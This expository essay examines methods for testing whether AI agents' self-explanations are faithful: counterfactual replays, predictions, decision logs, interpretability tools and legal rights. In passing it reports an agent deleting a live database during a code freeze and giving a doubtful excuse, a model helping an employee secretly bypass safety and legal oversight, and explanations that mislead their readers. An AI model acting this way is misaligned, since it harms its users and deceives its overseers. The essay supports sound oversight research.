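A language model can help find an explanation as well as word it if it has a way to test its ideas. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, in which a language model investigates a self-driving car's actions by sending commands to a driving simulator. If a user asks why the car moved into the left lane, the model can remove another vehicle from the scene, add one, make one act differently from a given moment, or look up what one was doing at a given time. The simulator reruns the scene and reports the result, and the model drafts an explanation. The model can repeat this for up to ten rounds before writing its final answer.

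In one scene, the self-driving car changed lanes as a second car was cutting in ahead of it. DeepSeek-R1, one of five models the researchers tried, reported that the self-driving car stayed in its lane when the simulator stopped the other car from cutting in, and concluded that it had changed lanes "exclusively" to avoid that car. If its report is right, the lane change depended on the other car, but this doesn't show that avoiding it was the only aim. GPT-4.1 explained the same lane change partly as a way of keeping up speed.

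The model in AXIS can introduce false reasons when it chooses what to simulate and when it summarizes the results, because nothing checks the final explanation against the simulations. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes removed a vehicle unrelated to its earlier tests, then based its next explanation on that result alone. AXIS stores the commands and results while it runs, so an engineer could save them and repeat the simulations.

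Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten traffic scenes. Another language model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with one the researchers had written and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. For all five models, the average rating was 0.23 to 0.64 points higher with AXIS than when the same model explained the scenes without the simulator. Claude 3.5 also used the explanations to predict where the car was heading and what it would do next. With AXIS, its predictions of the destination improved for four of the five models, but its predictions of the next action improved for two and got worse for three.

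These results probably overstate how much AXIS improves explanations. For each question, the researchers used the round whose explanation had scored best for correctness and general appeal, while a model without the simulator had only one attempt. DeepSeek-V3 rarely used the commands that test causes, which remove or redirect vehicles, yet its correctness score rose by 0.55 points, the second-largest gain. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from having more attempts. Many of the gains are also not much larger than their standard errors, and no people judged the explanations.

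### Purposes inferred from outside

Other researchers explain a car's behaviour without using the program that controls it. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, took 830 recorded drives and described each moment by features such as the car's speed and whether a pedestrian was ahead. They counted how often each action, and each new situation, followed from a given situation. They also wrote a list of desires that the car might have. The desire to let a pedestrian cross, for example, pairs situations in which a pedestrian is near a crossing with the actions of braking and stopping. They define the car's intention to fulfil a desire d from a situation s as a probability:

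I_d(s) = P(the car reaches one of d's situations and takes one of d's actions | it starts in s)

They attribute the intention to the car when this probability is at least 0.5. By this method, the car had at least one of the listed intentions 75.7% of the time, and when it did, it had a 92.0% chance of fulfilling the desire. Montese and colleagues treat the second figure as a measure of reliability. It measures how often the car goes on to do what it is said to intend, but doesn't show whether that intention caused the car's behaviour.

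In one recorded scene, the car was changing lanes and braked when another vehicle cut in without signalling. When the researchers queried their system about the braking, it answered that the purpose was to further a lane change to the left. The real purpose was probably to avoid a collision, but the researchers acknowledge that their list of desires didn't include that. The system chose the best reason available to it, much as the hospital robot's talking component did. Its answer also showed that the reason was weak, giving braking only a 20% chance of strengthening the intention to change lanes, and by just 0.008. A language model that rewrote the answer as a friendly sentence might well leave those numbers out.

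Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, a summary of her doctoral research for the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, discusses a very similar scene. She suggests that the answer might be that the car stopped because it intended to avoid a collision, which would require someone to have added that desire to the list. She also points out a flaw in the definition of intention. The method calculates the probability of each step as

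P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)

where a is the action and s′ the next situation. The factor P(a | s) reflects the car's choices, while P(s′ | s, a) reflects how the world responds. A high intention could therefore mean that the car tends to choose actions that lead to the outcome, or only that traffic makes the outcome likely whatever the car does. Montese is working on a measure to separate the two, and on inferring which desires a car puts first, but she has not yet reported results. She imagines a car that can say "I prioritised safety over lane-changing". If such a sentence came from a method that only observes the car, it would be an outsider's inference in the first person.

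### Agents that learned what to do

The Tufts design needs written rules, which many agents don't have. Engineers train a driving model or a robot arm on examples and rewards, and any norms it absorbs are spread through its parameters, where nobody can simply read them. Arnold and colleagues accept that some robots may be unsuitable for settings where people expect to talk to them, at least without a human nearby who can speak for them with more authority. That would be a considerable loss, since engineers turned to learning partly because they couldn't write adequate rules for tasks such as picking up an unfamiliar cup.

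Planning from explicit rules can also take a great deal of computing. The Tufts planner records whether the robot has satisfied or broken each rule for each item. Two rules and two items need four yes-or-no records, which have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. With two rules and 20 items there could be 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, and the planner would have to consider them together with every state of the shop. A better program might skip the many combinations that could never occur, but Arnold and colleagues say their system needs to become considerably more efficient before it can meet the time limits of real conversations.

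One compromise is to use learned components for seeing and moving, and explicit rules for choices that involve norms. The hospital robot could learn to steer round trolleys but choose its route by written rules. Its reasons would then be faithful only for the part of its behaviour that the rules control. If its learned vision system misread the sign on the door, the robot could truthfully say that it went in because it took the ward to be open, but it could not explain why it had misread the sign.

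For an agent that acts by writing commands, such as the one that deleted Jason Lemkin's database, written rules could realistically cover only a few kinds of action. A rule for his case might be

∀x. G¬(freeze ∧ live(x) ∧ deletes(x))

which forbids the agent to delete any live database x during a freeze on changes. Software that checked each command against this rule could block the deletion and give a faithful reason for blocking it. It couldn't say why the agent had tried to delete the database. Simulations like those in AXIS might help with that, because they can show what a learned agent responded to even when nobody can read its rules. But if they showed that the agent deletes databases whenever queries come back empty, that would explain the deletion without justifying it.

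## Checking a justification once it has been given

Anyone who doubts an agent's justification has to test it, unless the agent's answers come from the same rules that chose its actions. The hospital could rerun the robot's trip with one fact changed, see whether the robot's answer helps staff predict its routes, compare the answer with a log, or search the software for the reason. These checks need different kinds of access, and a false justification can pass some of them.

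### Running the trip again

A counterfactual test changes one factor and checks whether the agent still acts the same way. Suppose the manufacturer's engineers use a simulator of the hospital to replay the trip 200 times as it happened, with urgent medicine on board and a low battery. Corridor traffic and sensor readings vary slightly between replays, so the robot doesn't always take the same route. The engineers then run 200 replays with routine supplies and 200 with a full battery. The results below are made up for illustration.

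| Condition | Replays in which the robot entered the ward | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent medicine, low battery (as it happened) | 180 of 200 (90%) | |
| Routine supplies, low battery | 172 of 200 (86%) | 4 points |
| Urgent medicine, full battery | 24 of 200 (12%) | 78 points |

The robot cited urgency, which made a difference of 4 points, and left out the battery, which made a difference of 78. Even the 4 points may be noise. The standard error of the difference between the first two rates is

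√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 200) ≈ 0.032

or about 3 points, so the true effect of urgency could plausibly be anything from nothing to about 10 points. The engineers can say that urgency mattered far less than the battery, but not that it had no effect. With only 20 replays per condition, the standard error would be about 10 points. To get it down to 1 point, they would need about 2,100.

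These rates describe many replays, but the nurse asked about one trip. If a full battery never sends the robot into the ward when a low one would have kept it out, then in 12 of every 90 replays that ended in the ward, the robot would have gone in even with a full battery. The low battery made the difference in the other 78, so it probably did on the night she asked about (87%), though a blocked corridor might have sent the robot through her ward anyway.

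A back-up cause can hide the real reason for a decision. A different planner might send the robot into the ward if the battery is low and, if it isn't, send it in only if the medicine is urgent. When both are true, the robot goes in because the battery is low. But if the engineers charge the battery in the simulator, the robot still goes in because the medicine is urgent. If they leave the battery low and replace the medicine with routine supplies, it goes in again, so they might conclude that neither fact mattered. They would find the effect only by changing both together, and even then they would have to read the program to learn which fact it checks first. Two factors give four combinations to test, while ten give 1,024, so engineers need a good idea of what to suspect before they start.

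Physical events are also hard to replay. The simulator may leave out the wet floor or the trolley that influenced the real trip, and nobody can put the patients and staff back where they were. Changing one fact in a replay may change others. For example, if the robot drives faster on a full battery, the full-battery replays also test the effect of speed.

Agents that work only through text are easier to replay, because engineers can restore the text the agents were responding to. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the process in *Would this change your answer?* with a system called CHIVE. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and a second model flags unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. One investigation costs about one or two dollars.

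In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated which numbers a piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly get round a safety review and legal oversight. CHIVE traced this to a line in the model's instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". A model asked to justify such help could easily give a more respectable reason, and few listeners would guess the real one.

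Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as having an effect if it changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it changes the rate by 15 or less. They exclude results in between, edits that change several things at once, and behaviour that shifts with any trivial rewording. These rules make the verdicts more reliable but leave out moderate causes, such as a factor that changed the hospital robot's route on 30% of trips, which a ward sister would want to know about. They also warn that many of the explanations CHIVE writes after its experiments are probably partly wrong or incomplete.

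Engineers can have a model propose the test by asking it what change to the input would have changed its decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the edits proposed by larger models more often changed those models' decisions. Prompts that guided the models with a rationale produced smaller edits, closer to the evidence people would pick out, but the edits were less faithful. Engineers therefore still need to check a model's answer, which they can do easily by making the edit and running the model again.

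### Predicting what the agent does next

Even without a simulator, the nurse can check whether the robot's answer helps her predict where it will go. Researchers call this property of an explanation simulatability. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured it for 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered two-choice questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question, first without its explanation and then with it. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions. Except in the moral dilemmas, the two questions in a pair differed in at most two details.

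If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Predictors who improve from 70% to 80% have gained 10 of a possible 30 points, for a score of 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%, so their explanations did contain useful information. A score can also be negative. The hospital robot's answer, which cut the nurse's accuracy from 90% to 74% in the earlier example, scores (0.74 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or −160%.

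Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas, where the average score was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for questions about diabetes. The comparison is rough because Mayne and colleagues constructed the moral questions differently, but people most want justifications for moral decisions. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, killing the men again. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors.

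A good score is weak evidence that a model's explanation is faithful, because explanations from other models score nearly as well. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Scores fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. The drop appeared in all five model families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models know something about themselves that other models don't. But most of the benefit came from reasons that any capable model could have given without having made the decision.

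People may also benefit less than the predictor models did. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how a "robot", actually GPT-4, would answer yes-or-no questions. They were right 61.4% of the time without its explanations and 63.4% with them, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The two-point rise in accuracy, over 700 questions, could easily be chance, but the rise in confidence was large. Some people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. When language models made the predictions instead, the same kinds of explanation raised their accuracy by 15 to 30 points on average, and explanations written after the answer helped them about as much as step-by-step reasoning.

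Asking people whether an explanation satisfied them can't replace such tests. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues stress in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* that neither users' impressions nor their performance can establish faithfulness. They describe a check called sufficiency, which tests whether a system makes the same decision in other cases where the same explanation would apply. For the hospital robot, this check needs only a list of past trips. Suppose again that the battery is low on one trip in ten, that one delivery in five is urgent, and that the two are unrelated. If the replay rates also hold for ordinary trips, the robot enters the ward on about 20% of urgent trips but 87% of trips with a low battery. Urgency then can't be a sufficient reason for the shortcut, because the robot doesn't take it on about four in five urgent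 trips.

The list of trips would help less if urgent orders mostly came late at night, when the battery was also low. The false reason would then predict the robot's route quite well until somebody charged the robot in the evening.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes training models for simulatability by rewarding explanations that help an outside judge predict the model's behaviour. Its example is a model that says it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". The policy would be foolish, but if the model described it accurately, users would know exactly when it would refuse too much or too little. For someone supervising the agent, that is more useful than a justification that sounds wise but predicts nothing.

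### Comparing the answer with a record

Replays and predictions show how the robot tends to behave, but not what it did on a particular night. To find that out, the hospital needs a decision record, which logs the robot's inputs, options and choices as it decides. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that it should record the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning just before an accident, so that investigators can find out exactly why it made a wrong decision.

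*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft open standard for a robot's data recorder. Each entry has a date and time and can include sensor readings, motor positions, camera images, the robot's conversations, its battery level, and a code for its decision with a reason. In the paper's example, a wheeled robot turns left and logs the reason "obstacle detected". In the same entry, two of its eight infrared sensors read 0.23 and 0.15, and the others read 0.05. An investigator can therefore confirm that the sensors had detected something, but not that the detection caused the turn.

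Under this draft, the hospital robot's log could leave out everything the nurse needs, because battery level is optional, and so is the decision with its reason. Even a robot that logs its decisions may leave the reason blank. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest, so the relevant entries may be gone by the time someone complains. Data also flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't affect how the robot operates. Winfield and colleagues would like robots to use the recorder to answer "why did you just do that?", but they admit in a footnote that this would break the one-way rule.

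For the nurse's question, the log should contain the planner's data on the battery, the delivery and the ward's hours, as well as the routes it compared and how it scored them. It should also record the software version and the robot's answer. Suppose the planner adds a route's travel time in minutes to a penalty for draining the battery and picks the lower total. The log might show 6 + 0 for the shortcut and 11 + 20 for the longer way. Urgency doesn't appear in either sum, so the robot's answer must be wrong. The shortcut would still have had the lower total without the battery penalty, so an engineer would have to find out why the robot usually takes the longer way when it is charged.

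The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, has a standard that grades how transparent a system is to different groups of people. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft. For users, a robot reaches level 3 if it has a "why did you just do that?" function, and level 4 if it can also say what it would do in imagined situations. For accident investigators, level 2 requires a log of sensor readings, commands and movements, level 3 adds the robot's main decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* announced the finished standard, IEEE 7001-2021, and noted that simple event recorders in driverless cars had recorded what went wrong but not why.

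A robot's level for one group doesn't depend on its level for another, so under the draft a manufacturer could sell a robot that explains itself to users but keeps no log of reasons to check those explanations against. The draft defines transparency as honest information, so a false explanation would break the rules, but it would be hard to catch without such a log. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the standard with an imaginary company that designs a hospital cleaning robot and decides not to log its reasons because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. The delivery robot could also be described that way, yet the nurse and the manager disagree about its reason.

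A logged reason may not be the real one. The route scores are the numbers the planner compared, but a phrase such as "obstacle detected" comes from software that can be wrong. Members of the group that drafted the IEEE standard disagreed over whether systems should interpret their own data, because an interpretation can introduce errors or bias.

Agents built on language models make this problem worse, because much of what they log is text that the model wrote. A timestamp can prove that a model wrote its reasoning before it acted, which rules out a story invented in reply to a complaint, but not that the reasoning influenced the action. In the driving experiments, it sometimes had little influence. This text may also become less informative as models change. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor.

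The rest of an agent's log is more dependable. It can record which instructions, files and query results the model had received and which commands it ran. If it also records the exact model and settings, engineers can recreate the situation just before the action and run the counterfactual test from there.

### Looking inside, and training models to report

Another option is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works, instead of its text. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that translate activations into words. One answers questions about them, one describes them freely, and one breaks them down into labelled features. They gave an AI agent a transcript of a model's behaviour and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone.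 Using other agents didn't change this result, and neither did an overnight search for better prompts and settings.

The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. The tool that gives free descriptions described the feature as causing the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. An equivalent tool for the hospital robot might report that the software had registered a low battery and urgent medicine, which was never in doubt. The tools had done better in earlier studies of models that researchers had trained to hide a secret, probably because the conversation gave the models no reason to think about the secret, so it stood out. An ordinary cause is already in the conversation and doesn't stand out.

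These agents could only read the activations. Researchers can test causes directly by altering them, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did when they pushed models towards or away from using a tool. Such an experiment is another counterfactual test, but it changes the model's activations instead of its input.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to report whether a given edit would have changed what they had done, using CHIVE's results as the correct answers. The models improved on new cases and also on planted hints, which the training had not covered. This is encouraging because earlier methods had often worked only on hints. For example, a method from Hase and Potts gained 35 percentage points with hints but 2 on ordinary questions.

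The improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues also trained two small models on each other's behaviour, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models explaining themselves, but with different models and a different task. Models may have a little self-knowledge that outsiders lack, but neither study suggests it is enough to justify accepting a model's stated reasons without checking them.

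Some models were trained to explain themselves in their own words, which is closer to what the nurse wants. On new cases, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often false.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection more directly in 2025. He inserted the activation pattern for a concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. The most capable models sometimes named the concept, but usually they did not. Even a model that always noticed inserted concepts might not know which of several considerations had led it to delete a file.

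OpenAI researchers have tried training models to admit misconduct. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues had a model write a separate confession after its answer, saying whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty and scored the answer separately, so the model could admit a breach without losing any reward. This removes one incentive to please the listener. But confessions probably help more with establishing whether a model broke a rule than why it did, because whether it did is much easier to judge. The Replit agent had already admitted running commands without permission, but its claim that it had panicked was doubtful.

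### Which evidence counts for most

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) offers a way to rank these checks. The paper is about language models that explain people's decisions, for instance by predicting which gamble someone will choose and adding that the person dislikes losses. Wang would credit a model with prediction if it predicts the choice correctly, with a rationale if its reason is coherent and plausible, and with an explanation only if there is evidence linking that reason to whatever produced the choice. Accurate prediction and a plausible reason aren't enough, because one system could predict the choice and another could make up a reason for it.

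Wang asks anyone claiming more to state exactly what the account is supposed to have identified, and to show that a mere rationalizer would fail the same test. The evidence should suit the claim, and the claim should cover only the conditions tested. In the hospital example, the claim would be that the planner took urgency into account. The replays with routine supplies can settle whether it did. The wording of the justification can't, because a talking component with no access to the planner could produce the same sentence. The result would apply only to this version of the planner in this building.

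The same approach works for agents in general. Engineers have an advantage over psychologists because they can often run the same agent again. Wang's standard, applied to an agent's account of its own action, suggests roughly this order, from weakest to strongest.

| What the check finds | What it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners find the reason convincing | The reason is plausible | The agent may have invented it |
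| The model repeats the reason when questioned again | The account is consistent | It may be the same invention twice |
| The reason helps observers predict similar cases | It matches a pattern in the agent's behaviour | It may only coincide with the real cause |
| A log or an internal reading contains the cited fact | The agent had the information | The agent may not have used it |
| Changing only the cited fact changes the action | The fact made a difference under the conditions tested | The agent may have left out a more important cause |

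A complete log of the planner's calculation can be as strong as the evidence in the last row, because it shows the quantities that determined the choice. The possible error in that row is the easiest for a manufacturer to exploit. If urgency had changed the robot's route on 15% of trips and the battery on 60%, "the medicine was urgent" would pass the test but mislead the nurse about what the robot mainly responds to. Testers therefore have to examine the reasons the agent didn't mention as well as the one it did.

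### Who can ask for a check

Most people who hear a robot's justification cannot test it. Under the draft IEEE standard, the nurse is a user and might get a button for asking the robot why it acted as it did. The patients it woke are bystanders, and the levels of transparency for them begin with knowing that it is a robot and what data it collects. The log is for accident investigators, whose findings lawyers and expert witnesses can use, but a disturbed rest hour is unlikely to involve any of them. The hospital has the most influence before it buys the robot, when it can insist on a log of route scores and on replays after a complaint.

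Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organizations make using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The right applies when a decision has legal effects on a person, or affects them in a similarly significant way, and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand that the organization give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The article exempts systems used in critical infrastructure and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

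Steve, whose loan application a complex model rejected, could probably use Article 86 against his bank, but the nurse could not, because route planning for delivery robots isn't among the listed uses.

The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, The National Law Review reported that month. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the same classification of systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how far people can rely on it before then. Even when it applies in full, it will entitle Steve to an explanation but not to the model's logs or a rerun with a higher income. If the bank tells him that his income was too low, he will have to accept that explanation or persuade a regulator or court to investigate.
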